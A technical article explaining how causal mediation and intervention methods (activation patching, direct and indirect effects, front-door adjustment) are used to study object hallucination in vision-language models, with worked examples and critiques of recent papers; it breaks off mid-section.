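# Causal mediation and intervention methods for explaining errors in multimodal models

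## Vision-language models, object hallucination and the vocabulary of causes

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about pictures and read charts or documents. Sometimes the output describes an object as present when the image does not contain it. Researchers call this error object hallucination. They use causal methods to look for its source: they change the image, the question or some value inside the network, run the model again and measure how the answer changes.

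Suppose a VLM is shown a photograph of a kitchen counter with a sink, a kettle and a coffee machine, but no cup. Asked "Is there a cup?", it answers "yes". The part of the network that processes the image may have represented the kettle's handle as something like a cup. Kitchens and cups may have appeared together so often in the training data that a kitchen is enough to produce the "yes". Or the model may answer "yes" to almost any question of this form, whatever the picture. The wrong answer is equally consistent with all three explanations, so telling them apart takes experiments that require some knowledge of how the network works.

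### From image to answer

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual vision-language model as an image encoder, a large language model and an alignment network that joins the two. Developers first train the encoder and the language model separately, then train the joined system on captioned images, and finally on instructions and questions about particular images.

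The encoder divides the picture into small patches and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each patch. In many VLMs the alignment network is a projector, a small network that converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. Its outputs, the visual tokens, enter the language model before the question. Language models of this kind pass information only from earlier positions to later ones. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that the question therefore cannot affect the visual tokens. For the kitchen photograph, the visual tokens are the same whether the question is about a cup or a giraffe.

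Some VLMs take in the image differently. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, compare five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They describe Qwen3-VL as placing image embeddings directly alongside the text embeddings. Llama-3.2-Vision keeps the image outside the sequence of word tokens, and 8 of its 40 layers are cross-attention layers that fetch information from it.

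The language model keeps a hidden state for each position, typically a vector of a few thousand numbers, and updates it layer by layer. Each layer has several attention heads. A head assigns a weight to every position it can draw on, mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the hidden state. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the hidden state at one position alone and adds its result too. In short:

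hidden state after a layer = hidden state before it + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. For the kitchen question, the useful number is the logit difference, here the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". It is positive when "yes" scores higher.

An error can start anywhere along this route, including after the image encoder. Veikherman and colleagues tested this by asking models about the colour, material or shape of an object and training probes, which are small classifiers, on the models' internal values. They estimate that the visual tokens already carried the evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Their conservative lower bounds are 77.5% and 61.0%, which rest on an assumption about how the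 probe behaves when the relevant object becomes easier or harder to see. These results are a reason not to assume that a wrong answer means a badly processed image, though the percentages don't carry over to the kitchen example, where there is no cup to encode.

### Three ways to count the error

The oldest of the common measures works on free captions. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which comes in two versions:

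CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

In one of their examples, a caption puts a woman with a cell phone on a bench, but the photograph has no bench. One of the three mentioned objects is hallucinated, so CHAIRi is 0.33, and CHAIRs counts the whole caption as hallucinated. The method covers 80 object categories from MS COCO, a widely used collection of photographs with labelled objects. A synonym list maps words such as "player" to the category "person". An object counts as present if either the labels or the human-written captions include it.

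CHAIR scores are sensitive to the wording of the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for a brief description instead of a short caption, which is roughly the same task, its average caption grew from 64.3 to 90.7 words and its CHAIRi rose from 10.5% to 18.8%.

Partly for that reason, Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which replaces captions with questions of the form "Is there a cup in the image?" Half the questions concern objects that are present, and the other half concern absent objects chosen in one of three ways. Random sampling might select a giraffe for the kitchen image. Popular sampling selects the most frequent objects in the whole image collection. Adversarial sampling selects those that most often occur together with the objects in the picture, which for the kitchen might include a cup. InstructBLIP, the best of the models they tested,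 scored 88.7% accuracy with random objects, 81.4% with popular ones and 74.4% with adversarial ones.

The original POPE test on MS COCO used 500 images and six questions per image for each sampling method. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes the larger version now in use, with three image collections and 27,000 questions. Accuracy on POPE can be misleading without the share of "yes" answers. The early model MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every popular and adversarial question. Its accuracy was exactly 50%, which looks like guessing, but it had said that every absent object was present.

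*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines captions with yes/no questions on 1,004 images. The questions cover whether an object is present, its attributes (state, number or action) and its relations (whether two objects touch). Wrongly saying that a cup is present is an existence error, while calling a steel kettle red is an attribute error. AMBER also reports how many of the annotated objects a caption covers, since a model can lower its CHAIR score by writing less. Researchers still use the benchmark, for instance in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026).

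### How common it is in recent models

It depends heavily on what one asks. On adversarial POPE questions, Liu and colleagues report hallucination rates from 12.6% for InternVL3-8B to 15.9% for Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. They sort the answers into correct "no" and false "yes", so the rate reads as a share of questions about absent objects. (If their sample also contained the usual half of questions about present objects, the rate per absent object would be about twice as high.)

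Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DO-Bench*, generated 124 scenes, edited a typical object out of each, and tested both closed and open models. GPT-5.2 reached 85.7% accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 85.2% and Gemini 3 Flash 88.5%, against 74.4% for the best open model. Not all of the errors were hallucinations. Only about 2% of GPT-5.2's "yes" answers concerned an absent object, while it missed a present object about a fifth of the time. About 9% of Gemini 3 Flash's "yes" answers were false. These results do not give an everyday error rate, partly because many of the questions follow a leading statement, such as a user's claim to be certain that the object is not there.

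Hallucination appears less common in captions. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade*, found very few hallucinations in one-sentence descriptions by five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. However, they used only 200 images, and their prompt told the models to leave out objects that do not help explain the scene. This instruction suppresses mentions of incidental objects, such as a stray cup on a counter.

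Strong models rarely invent objects in a short description, but open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters still get a noticeable share of questions wrong when asked about objects that would be plausible in the image but are absent. Neither study of closed models covers the systems released in summer and autumn 2026.

### Causes in the kitchen

A causal graph is a drawing of which variables act on which. An arrow from A to B means that A is a direct cause of B: change A, keep every other variable in the graph as it was, and B may change. For the kitchen question a simple graph looks like this:

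```
kitchen scene --> visual tokens --> attention heads and MLPs --> "yes"


^
question "Is there a cup?" --------------------+
```

Now suppose a researcher collects thousands of photographs without cups and finds that the model answers "yes" more often when a coffee machine is in view. This is an observation, because the researcher did not change what was in the photographs, and it does not show that coffee machines cause the error. Coffee machines are mostly found in kitchens, and the kitchen setting may produce the "yes" by itself. If so, the kitchen is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together even if neither causes the other.

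An intervention sets the variable instead. The researcher erases the coffee machine from each kitchen photograph, leaves the rest alone and asks again. Statisticians write the difference as

P("yes" | coffee machine) versus P("yes" | do(coffee machine))

The left expression is the probability of a "yes" among pictures that happen to contain a coffee machine, and the right one is the probability when someone has added a coffee machine to the picture, whatever the room. If erasing the coffee machine doesn't change the answer, the coffee machine is not the cause, but the kitchen may still be.

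Real data have the same problem. Li and colleagues counted the objects that four early VLMs hallucinated in images containing a dining table. On average, 56% to 66% of these objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables in MS COCO, which is consistent with the table causing the error. But the ten most frequent objects in MS COCO overall accounted for 42% to 55% of hallucinated objects, and objects that are common everywhere also tend to be common near tables. The counts alone therefore cannot show whether the models hallucinate these objects because of the table or because the objects are common overall.

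A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts. For example, the treatment, meaning the cause under study, might be the whole scene, either a kitchen or a garage. If the kitchen changes the output of an attention head, and that output raises the score for "yes", the head's output is a mediator. Comparing only cases with the same value of a confounder removes a false link, but doing the same with a mediator removes part of the real effect. This is useful for measuring how much of the effect passes through that head, but it is a mistake when the aim is to measure the whole effect.

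### Why attention statistics mislead

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) found that, at most positions in a caption, LLaVA-1.5-7B gives words for hallucinated objects at least as much image attention as words for real ones. The study used 5,000 samples from MS COCO and averaged the attention weights over all heads in the middle layers and over the 20 image patches with the most attention. When it compared words without separating them by position, words for real objects had higher weights. That correlation is the evidence for a popular explanation of object hallucination, which holds that the model attends too little to the image when it produces the false word.

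The reversal comes from two facts about position. Attention to the image falls as the caption gets longer, and hallucinated objects tend to appear late. Some invented numbers show how that works:

| | Early in the caption | Late in the caption | Average over all mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 0.30 (80% of mentions) | 0.10 (20% of mentions) | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated objects | 0.32 (20% of mentions) | 0.12 (80% of mentions) | 0.16 |

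Hallucinated objects have higher attention in both columns but lower attention on average, because most of them occur at positions where attention is low for every word. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which position confounds the relationship between attention and error.

Zohrabi and colleagues also treat repetition as a confounder. First mentions of an object draw more image attention than later ones, and when the two are compared separately, the gap between real and hallucinated objects largely disappears. Repetition fits the definition of a confounder less well than position does, because a caption may mention an object again because it is really in the image, in which case correctness causes repetition. Confounding by position is still enough to invalidate the simple argument from average attention. Attention could nevertheless affect hallucination, since an average over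 hundreds of heads can hide a few that matter, and position may not be the only common cause.

Testing whether attention affects the answer requires setting the attention and observing the result. Neural networks are unusually well suited to this because a researcher can read every internal value, overwrite any of them and rerun the rest of the computation on the same image and question. A doctor can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment, but a researcher can run the kitchen photograph through a VLM twice, changing only one head's output, so no confounder can explain a change in the answer. Activation patching applies this method by copying a value from one run into another.

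Veikherman and colleagues used probes to sort errors by whether the probes detected the visual evidence, then intervened by increasing attention to the region of the relevant object. The intervention corrected errors at twice the rate where the evidence had been detected as where it had not, so the probe results had some bearing on which errors could be corrected.

A researcher who intervenes on a network's internals can set a value that the network would never produce by itself, and Zohrabi and colleagues warn that methods that alter attention often make captions less fluent. If an answer changes from "yes" to "no" after such an intervention, the change may reflect general damage to the network rather than the removal of a cause. These experiments also require access to the internals, which the makers of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 do not give to outsiders. When studying those models, outside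 researchers can change little more than the image and the question.

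## Total, direct and indirect effects, and what it means to hold a mediator fixed

If a researcher overwrites one hidden state and the model's answer about the cup changes from "yes" to "no", that state clearly matters on this image. Measuring how much of the kitchen's influence passes through the state is harder, because there are several ways to define that amount, and they can give very different percentages for the same network.

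The definitions come largely from epidemiology. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, Robins and Greenland (1992) studied how to separate an exposure's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. In 2001 the computer scientist Judea Pearl extended this kind of analysis to nonlinear models in general. Most earlier work had relied on linear models, in which the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect. Neural networks are nonlinear, and their direct and indirect effects often don't add up this way.

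### Four runs of the same network

Let Y be the outcome, here the "yes" minus "no" logit difference for "Is there a cup?". Let x be the treatment: x = 1 is the kitchen photograph, and x = 0 is a picture of the same kettle in front of a plain background. Neither contains a cup. M is one hidden state partway through the network, and M(x) is the value it takes when the network runs on image x. Then

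Y(x, M(x')) = the logit difference on image x, with the hidden state at the value it takes on image x'

If x and x' are the same, this is an ordinary run. If they differ, the researcher runs the network on one image and overwrites the hidden state with the value it takes on the other. The numbers below are invented.

| Run | Image | Source of the hidden state | "yes" minus "no" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
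| Y(0, M(0)) | plain | plain | −2.0 | no |
| Y(1, M(0)) | kitchen | plain | −1.5 | no |
| Y(0, M(1)) | plain | kitchen | −0.5 | no |
| Y(1, M(1)) | kitchen | kitchen | +1.0 | yes |

Five of the standard effects are differences between two of these runs:

| Effect | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 3.0 |
| Natural direct effect | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 0.5 |
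| Total direct effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) | 1.5 |
| Natural indirect effect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 1.5 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | 2.5 |

Both direct effects change the image while the hidden state stays put, so they measure what the kitchen does by every other route. The natural direct effect keeps the state at its plain-background value and the total direct effect keeps it at its kitchen value. Both indirect effects move only the hidden state. The natural one does so in the plain picture and the total one in the kitchen photograph. (Robins and Greenland's name for the natural direct effect is the "pure" direct effect, which is perhaps clearer.)

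The sixth effect is the controlled direct effect, Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), where m is any value the researcher chooses. With a single pair of images, choosing m = M(0) gives the natural direct effect and choosing m = M(1) gives the total direct effect. Over many images, the controlled and natural effects differ because the controlled effect uses the same m for every image, while the natural effect uses each image's own M(0). Setting a hidden state to zero, or to its average over a dataset, therefore gives a controlled effect, usually at a value that neither image would have produced.

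The choice of m can change the result a great deal. This equation reproduces all four runs if m is a scale on which M(0) is 0 and M(1) is 1:

Y = −2.0 + 0.5x + 1.5m + 1.0xm

Under this equation, the controlled direct effect is 0.5 + m. If the equation also holds at values the four runs did not test, the effect is 1.0 when the mediator is halfway between its two states (m = 0.5) and zero when m = −0.5. A description of the kitchen's direct effect is therefore incomplete unless it gives the value at which the mediator was held.

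The direct and indirect effects also depend on how much of the network counts as the mediator. If the mediator is the hidden state at a single position, later layers can still read the kitchen from other positions. If the researcher instead overwrites the hidden states at every position after some layer, a model that places the image in the token sequence has no other route from the image to the output. The direct effect is then zero and the whole effect is indirect, whatever the network has learned. In Llama-3.2-Vision, the direct effect can be nonzero because later cross-attention layers can read the image information again.

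### Why the natural effects do not add up to the total

The two natural effects sum to 2.0, but the total effect is 3.0. The missing 1.0 is the interaction between the image and the hidden state:

interaction = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0))

= 1.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 − 2.0 = 1.0

The kitchen's hidden state raises the logit difference by 1.5 in the plain picture and by 2.5 in the kitchen photograph. The effect may be larger in the kitchen photograph because, for instance, a later attention head uses the hidden state to attend to objects that go with cups, and only that photograph contains a coffee machine.

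Two other sums are always exact:

total effect = natural direct effect + total indirect effect = 0.5 + 2.5

total effect = total direct effect + natural indirect effect = 1.5 + 1.5

Each sum includes the interaction in only one of the two effects, direct or indirect, so the share of the total effect that goes through the mediator is 83% by the first sum (2.5 out of 3.0) and 50% by the second (1.5 out of 3.0). Both are valid answers to different questions.

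The 83% comes from replacing the kitchen's hidden state with the plain one. The kitchen photograph then scores −1.5 and the model correctly answers "no", so the error on this image requires the kitchen's hidden state. The 50% comes from inserting the kitchen's hidden state into the plain picture. This raises the score to −0.5, but the answer is still "no", so the hidden state is not sufficient to produce the error. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments could easily conclude that the error comes from this hidden state, after the removal, or from somewhere else, after the insertion.

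Interaction can also be negative. Suppose both mixed runs had scored +0.5, with the other two unchanged. Each natural effect would then be 2.5, and their sum would be 5.0, compared with a total effect of 3.0. Either route would be enough for a "yes", so removing one would lower the score by only 0.5. In a network with this kind of redundancy, a small effect from removing a component is weak evidence that it plays no part in the error.

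These percentages also depend on the scale of the outcome. If we count the answer itself, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the hidden state's share of the effect in the original example is 100% by removal and 0% by insertion. If we convert the scores into probabilities, assuming the model can only say "yes" or "no", the four runs give 12%, 18%, 38% and 73%, and the shares are 90% by removal and 42% by insertion.

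Whether the effects interact also depends on the scale. If the ordinary kitchen run had scored 0.0 instead of +1.0, the natural direct and indirect effects would have added up exactly to the total effect in logits. In probabilities, the separate effects would have been 6 and 26 percentage points, which add up to 32, while the total effect would have been 38.

A mediated share makes even less sense when the two routes have opposite effects. Walking to work gives people exercise but also exposes some of them to more polluted air. The benefit and the harm to the heart could cancel, making the total effect zero and the mediated share undefined. The same could happen if one route raised a model's score for "yes" while another lowered it.

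The meaning of these names also depends on which input is called the baseline. If a researcher calls the kitchen photograph the baseline and the plain picture the treatment, the natural indirect effect becomes Y(1, M(0)) − Y(1, M(1)) in the notation above, which is the original total indirect effect with its sign reversed. Two studies can therefore report a "natural indirect effect" after running opposite experiments, so it is safer to compare their formulas than their labels. The same caution applies to work on language bias, which treats the path from the question to the answer as a direct effect.

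### Setting a mediator is different from adjusting for it

In all of these definitions the researcher sets the mediator. A common alternative is to record it, add it to a regression and see how much of the treatment's coefficient remains. The regression compares cases with the same value of M, which differs from holding M fixed because those cases may also differ in other ways. Comparing only cases with the same M can itself create such differences.

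Here is a second invented example. A researcher pastes kettles onto kitchen or plain backgrounds at random. Half of the kettles have a handle that looks like a cup. One internal feature turns on if the picture has a kitchen background, a cup-like handle or both. The model's answer depends on the handle alone, which it reads by another route. The four kinds of picture are equally common:

| Background | Cup-like handle | Feature | "yes" minus "no" |
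|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen | yes | on | 0.0 |
| kitchen | no | on | −2.0 |
| plain | yes | on | 0.0 |
| plain | no | off | −2.0 |

The background has no effect here, since for either kind of handle the score is the same in a kitchen as on a plain background. But among the pictures in which the feature is on, the average score is −1.0 with a kitchen and 0.0 with a plain background. After adjusting for the feature, the kitchen therefore appears to lower the score by 1.0.

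A plain picture can turn the feature on only if it has the cup-like handle, so selecting pictures with the feature on gives the plain group more of these handles, even though the researcher assigned the backgrounds at random. Economists call a variable like this a bad control. Setting the feature by hand would have given the right answer, because it doesn't change which pictures have the handle.

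Robins and Greenland showed that adjusting for the mediator, the most common method at the time, can give a biased estimate of the direct effect. Randomly assigning the treatment does not prevent this bias. It makes the treatment groups comparable overall, but the mediator and the outcome can still have a common cause.

Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) are careful about this in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, a study of text-only models. They edited the weights of open models of up to 14 billion parameters. A weight matrix can be broken down into directions ordered by strength, and they deleted the strongest 1% in selected layers. When they did this to the matrices that determine where attention goes in Llama-3.1-8B, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 25.1 points. A random edit of matched size lowered the score by only 2.6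 points. This is good evidence that the edit itself caused the damage, since they changed the weights and compared results on the same questions before and after.

They then examined how the edit produced its effect. On 400 paired examples, attention in the selected heads became more spread out (its entropy rose by 42%), and the share of attention on relevant tokens fell by 18 points. Errors in which the model attached a value to the wrong person or quantity rose by 21 points. When they added both attention measures to a regression, the coefficient of the edit shrank by 46%.

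Shihab and colleagues explicitly decline to report that 46% of the damage passes through attention. They describe the regression as "not a natural-direct-effect estimator" because they did not set the two attention measures experimentally, and those measures may share unmeasured causes with the errors. For example, a question with many similar quantities could both spread the attention and make mistakes more likely. To measure the natural direct effect, one would run the edited model with its attention weights fixed at their values from the unedited model. The remaining damage would be the part that does not require the change in attention.

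### The term that no patient can supply

The mixed runs are much harder to obtain for people. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomized crossover trial, in which each participant is observed both with and without the exposure, cannot separate the direct and indirect effects without special assumptions. In the kitchen example, such a trial would yield the −2.0 and the +1.0, and therefore the total effect, but neither of the mixed runs needed to split it.

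The natural direct effect needs the mixed term Y(1, M(0)): a person's outcome with the exposure, if the intermediate variable had stayed at the value it would have had without the exposure. Statisticians call this a cross-world quantity, because it combines two histories that cannot both happen to the same person at the same time. They usually estimate its average with an assumption called cross-world independence. It requires that, for every value m, the outcome a person would have under Y(1, m) is statistically independent of that person's M(0), at least among people with the same measured characteristics. Under this assumption

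average of Y(1, M(0)) = sum over m of [average of Y(1, m)] × [share of people with M(0) = m]

Another invented example shows how the formula fails when the assumption is false. Suppose an enzyme is active without a drug in half of all patients. The drug improves these patients by 4 points if the enzyme is active and does nothing if it is inactive. It does nothing for the other half in either case. A trial that randomized both the drug and the enzyme's state would find an average improvement of 2 with the drug and an active enzyme, and 0 with the drug and an inactive one. The formula would then give ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. But if every patient took the drug with the enzyme kept in its drug-free state, half would improve by 4 points and the others not at all, so the true average is 2. The formula fails because the patients whose enzyme is active without the drug are also the ones who benefit from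 it.

In principle, doctors could avoid the assumption by measuring M(0) in a patient, then giving the drug while forcing the intermediate variable back to that value. This would work only if the first stage had no lasting effect on the patient and doctors could set the variable exactly, which is rarely realistic. A network with fixed weights meets both conditions. To compute Y(1, M(0)), a researcher stores M(0) from the run on the plain picture and puts it into the run on the kitchen photograph.

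The first run does not affect the second, and the same input produces the same logits each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. Random sampling can vary the words a model writes, but it happens after the logits are computed. The researcher doesn't need to assume anything about how Y(1, m) and M(0) vary together, because both come from the same network and the same pair of images. This is the simplest form of activation patching. The result is exact for the mixed run, although the network may never enter that combination of states by itself.

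### Independence does not make the effects add up

Cross-world independence helps in estimating the mixed term, but readers can easily expect too much of it. In *CausalPrune*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use mediation to decide which visual tokens a VLM can drop to save computation. Their treatment is whether a single visual token is present or masked. They define the natural direct and indirect effects as above, and claim in their appendix that the two sum to the total effect under cross-world independence.

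The kitchen example shows that this is wrong. For one network and one pair of images, M(0), M(1) and the four outcomes are fixed numbers. A fixed number is statistically independent of everything, so cross-world independence holds trivially. Yet the natural effects sum to 2.0, while the total effect is 3.0.

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect only if the interaction is zero, or zero on average when the effects are averaged over many images. Independence doesn't guarantee this, because it describes how quantities vary together across cases, while the sum depends on the size of the four outcomes. A VLM's architecture doesn't guarantee it either. Attention multiplies values by weights that depend on other values, and MLPs are nonlinear, so interactions are to be expected.

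CausalPrune also defines the mediator for a visual token inconsistently. In the main text, the mediator consists of the hidden states of the other tokens, but in the appendix it is the token's own hidden state. If these hidden states together contain everything that the layer passes on, the direct effect in the main text is the indirect effect in the appendix, and vice versa.

Zheng and colleagues also write that one can compute both effects from the model's forward pass without interventions. But their formula for the natural direct effect uses the expected output when the token is present and the hidden state has the value it takes when the token is masked. Ordinary runs almost never contain that combination, because the token's presence changes the state, so one has to overwrite the state to create it.

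This probably matters little for the pruning itself. CausalPrune ranks tokens by a score that multiplies how strongly the output responds to a token's hidden state by how much that state changes when the token is removed. The score doesn't require computing the natural direct and indirect effects separately. Its derivation also replaces the network with a linear approximation, in which there are no interactions and the two effects do add up to the total effect. On LLaVA-1.5-7B with 128 visual tokens, leaving out the mediation analysis lowers the average benchmark score from 63.2 to 63.0. This suggests that the mediation score helps slightly in practice, but it doesn't test the decomposition, since a ranking can work well even if the effects behind it don't add up.

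### When the mediator is part of the input

Rerunning the network solves the cross-world problem only for mediators inside the network. Suppose the treatment is the type of room, kitchen or garage, and the mediator is the set of objects in it. Measuring the natural direct effect of the kitchen would require a photograph of this kitchen with the objects it would have contained if it had been a garage. Rerunning the network cannot reveal what those objects are, because they depend on the world rather than the network, so the difficulty is the same as with patients.

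A researcher can still edit the same kettle and toolbox into both rooms, which gives a controlled direct effect for that set of objects. Drawing the objects at random from photographs of real garages instead gives an average that does not depend on what this kitchen would have contained. Both experiments are legitimate, but neither gives the natural direct effect. Some combinations are also barely possible, because a room with tyres on the floor and no sink, cooker or worktop may no longer count as a kitchen.

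Han, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem with text in *Beyond Surface Structure*. They asked whether language models answer from a question's meaning, which they call its deep structure, or from its wording, which they call its surface structure. In their notation, T = 1 is an edit that changes both the meaning and the wording, and T = 0 is an edit that changes only the wording. The mediator is the resulting wording, s(T). For the question "What is 50 times 20?", masking "50" is a T = 1 edit and masking "is" is a T = 0 edit.

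They define the direct effect of meaning by subtracting one change from another, each measured against the answer to the original question. The original answer cancels, which leaves

direct effect = Y(1, s(1)) − Y(0, s(1))

Here the mediator stays at s(1), its value after the edit to the meaning. One cannot change a question's meaning without changing its wording, so any run with the altered meaning has the wording s(1). To isolate the effect of the meaning, one has to subtract a run with the same wording and the original meaning. In the terms used above, the result is a total direct effect. In the kitchen example, the total direct effect is 1.5 and the natural direct effect is 0.5, so the two are not interchangeable.

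But the run to be subtracted does not exist. It would need a question that reads "What is [mask] times 20?" and still contains the 50. Han and colleagues recognise this and use Y(0, s(0)) instead, the run in which only the wording has changed. Their computed score is therefore

Y(1, s(1)) − Y(0, s(0))

which has the form of the total effect of T. It exceeds the intended direct effect by Y(0, s(1)) − Y(0, s(0)), the natural indirect effect through the wording. If the two edits disturb the wording equally, this difference is zero and the approximation is exact.

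Han and colleagues try to keep the difference between the two versions small. When they mask a key word in one version, they mask a nearby unimportant word in the other. Where masking does not suit the task, they have Claude 3.5 Sonnet rephrase the question with as few changes as possible. For one question about practising a skill with a newspaper, one version mentions using newspapers "to wrap gifts" and the other "to read articles".

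Their score is the share of answers that change when an edit alters the meaning, minus the share that change when it alters only the wording. Most of the models they tested had a positive score, which they interpret as reliance on meaning. That is plausible, since a model that ignored meaning would probably react about equally to both kinds of edit. The size of the score is less reliable as a measure of the size of the direct effect. A missing number may disrupt a sentence more than a missing "is", even apart from the change in meaning, and nobody can construct the run that would measure this difference.

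## Changing the image or the prompt to measure total effects

Measuring a total effect takes only ordinary runs, as when a researcher erases the coffee machine from a kitchen photograph without a cup and asks about the cup again. Nobody overwrites anything inside the network, so every hidden state is free to respond to the edit. Over many photographs,

total effect of the coffee machine = average of [Y(with the machine) − Y(same photograph without it)]

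The outcome Y can be the logit difference ("yes" minus "no"), or it can be 1 for a false "yes" and 0 for a correct "no". The second version also works for closed models that return only text.

The result can be attributed to the coffee machine only if nothing else differs between the two runs. The question, the surrounding instructions, the resolution and the decoding settings all have to stay the same. The rest of the picture also has to stay the same, which is harder because erasing the machine means inventing the worktop behind it.

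The edit should also leave the correct answer unchanged. Without the coffee machine, the correct answer is still "no", so any change in the model's answer is a change in the error. If the researcher erases a cup, the correct answer goes from "yes" to "no", and a model that changes its answer has responded correctly to the edit. A "yes" after the edit is a hallucination, but it could come from the kitchen, a remnant of the cup or a general tendency to answer "yes". Several benchmarks nevertheless work this way. *HII-DPO* (2026), for example, removes prominent objects from pictures and attributes the hallucinations that follow to the remaining scene. That explanation is plausible, but showing it requires a further comparison that changes the scene while keeping the object absent.

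### A rabbit in the corner

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Who Brings the Frisbee*, made an early attempt to find such causes in captions, using two models that are now old, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2. In their main example, a boy runs across a grass field, and InstructBLIP's caption describes a frisbee in his hand that is not in the photograph. They suspected that the field caused the error. On the AMBER benchmark, they found that hallucinated objects often appeared in captions that also correctly mentioned a tree, water, a road or a beach, but recognised that this could be a spurious correlation.

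Their causal graph contains the image, the question, the answer and two hidden variables: the model's concept of the target object and a context factor, such as the field. Ideally the answer would not depend on the context, but they argue that in a real model the context affects both the concept of the object and the answer, and so confounds the two.

They changed the input in three ways. In the first, they pasted a small picture of a rabbit into the top left corner. In the second, they removed one object of a kind that often accompanied hallucinations, and used inpainting software, which invents plausible pixels, to fill the hole. In the third, they left the image alone and split the prompt into two steps, asking for the foreground first and then for the background. These are the results on AMBER, in per cent:

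| Input | InstructBLIP: CHAIR | InstructBLIP: captions with a hallucination | mPLUG-Owl2: CHAIR | mPLUG-Owl2: captions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9.0 | 38.8 | 9.0 | 40.4 |
| Rabbit pasted | 5.5 | 27.2 | 6.4 | 29.0 |
| Object removed | 11.7 | 46.2 | 12.9 | 46.0 |
| Two-step prompt | 5.6 | 27.8 | 5.6 | 26.5 |

Huang and colleagues write that removal produced lower CHAIR scores, but in their results table the AMBER scores rose for both models. Their next remarks, on why removal might fail to reduce hallucination, fit the table better. On 500 COCO photographs, removal lowered InstructBLIP's CHAIRi from 16.1% to 15.0% but raised mPLUG-Owl2's from 17.5% to 19.6%.

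The pasted rabbit clearly changed the captions, but the grass is in both versions of the picture, and Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that pasting hardly alters the context. The drop is therefore an effect of the rabbit and can't show that the field made the model mention the frisbee. InstructBLIP also mentioned fewer of the real objects after the pasting, which could also explain the drop. Removal is a more direct test because it takes away a suspected trigger. On AMBER, the error went up after removal, either because the removed objects were not the cause or because the edits introduced new problems.

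Their test of what kind of object to add gives a better comparison. For mPLUG-Owl2 on COCO, they added either an object from the same broad category as something in the picture or an unrelated one, such as a bird in a kitchen. They either pasted the object in directly or used inpainting to blend it with the background.

| Added object | CHAIRi when pasted | CHAIRi when blended |
|---|---|---|
| Related | 15.8% | 19.0% |
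| Unrelated | 12.1% | 14.5% |

Without an added object, CHAIRi was 17.5%. Both rows involve an added object, so its presence alone can't explain the difference between them. The relation between the objects is a reasonable explanation, though an unrelated object may also attract more attention. Recall, the share of real objects that the captions mention, rose from 76.1% to 96.6% with an unrelated pasted object, whereas the rabbit had lowered it to 71.7%. This calls for caution, because it is hard to see why adding a bird to a kitchen would make a model name almost all the real objects.

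### A "total causal effect" that cannot be negative

Huang and colleagues define the total causal effect in their own way. They give each caption a hallucination score H and measure the share of images for which the intervention lowers H.

Suppose that removing a tree improves 30 captions out of 100, worsens another 30 by the same amount and leaves 40 unchanged. The standard total effect on H is zero, but this measure gives 0.30. The measure would still give 0.30 if the edit improved 30 captions and worsened the other 70. It could even be positive for an intervention that does nothing. Huang and colleagues ran mPLUG-Owl2 at a temperature of 0.7, at which models normally choose words partly at random, so a second caption of the same unedited photograph will sometimes contain fewer hallucinations than the first.

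The CHAIR scores are more useful because changes in them are ordinary estimates of a total effect, which can be positive or negative. For InstructBLIP on AMBER, pasting lowered CHAIR by 3.5 percentage points and removal raised it by 2.7.

### Two-step prompting and the front-door formula

The *Supplemental Material for Who Brings the Frisbee* (2025) gives the wording of the two-step prompt. The first step asks the model to "describe the foreground and ignore the background in the image". The second gives the model that description and asks for the other contents in the background. Huang and colleagues present this as a form of front-door adjustment.

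Front-door adjustment is Pearl's method for estimating an effect when an unmeasured confounder influences both the cause and the outcome. His usual example is smoking. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, one can estimate the effect of smoking on tar and of tar on cancer and combine them, even if some unmeasured gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. With X as the cause, S as the intermediate variable and A as the outcome, the formula is

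P(A | do(x)) = sum over s of P(s | x) × [sum over x' of P(A | s, x') × P(x')]

Front-door adjustment requires that X affects A only through S, that nothing confounds X and S, and that controlling for X removes any confounding of S and A.

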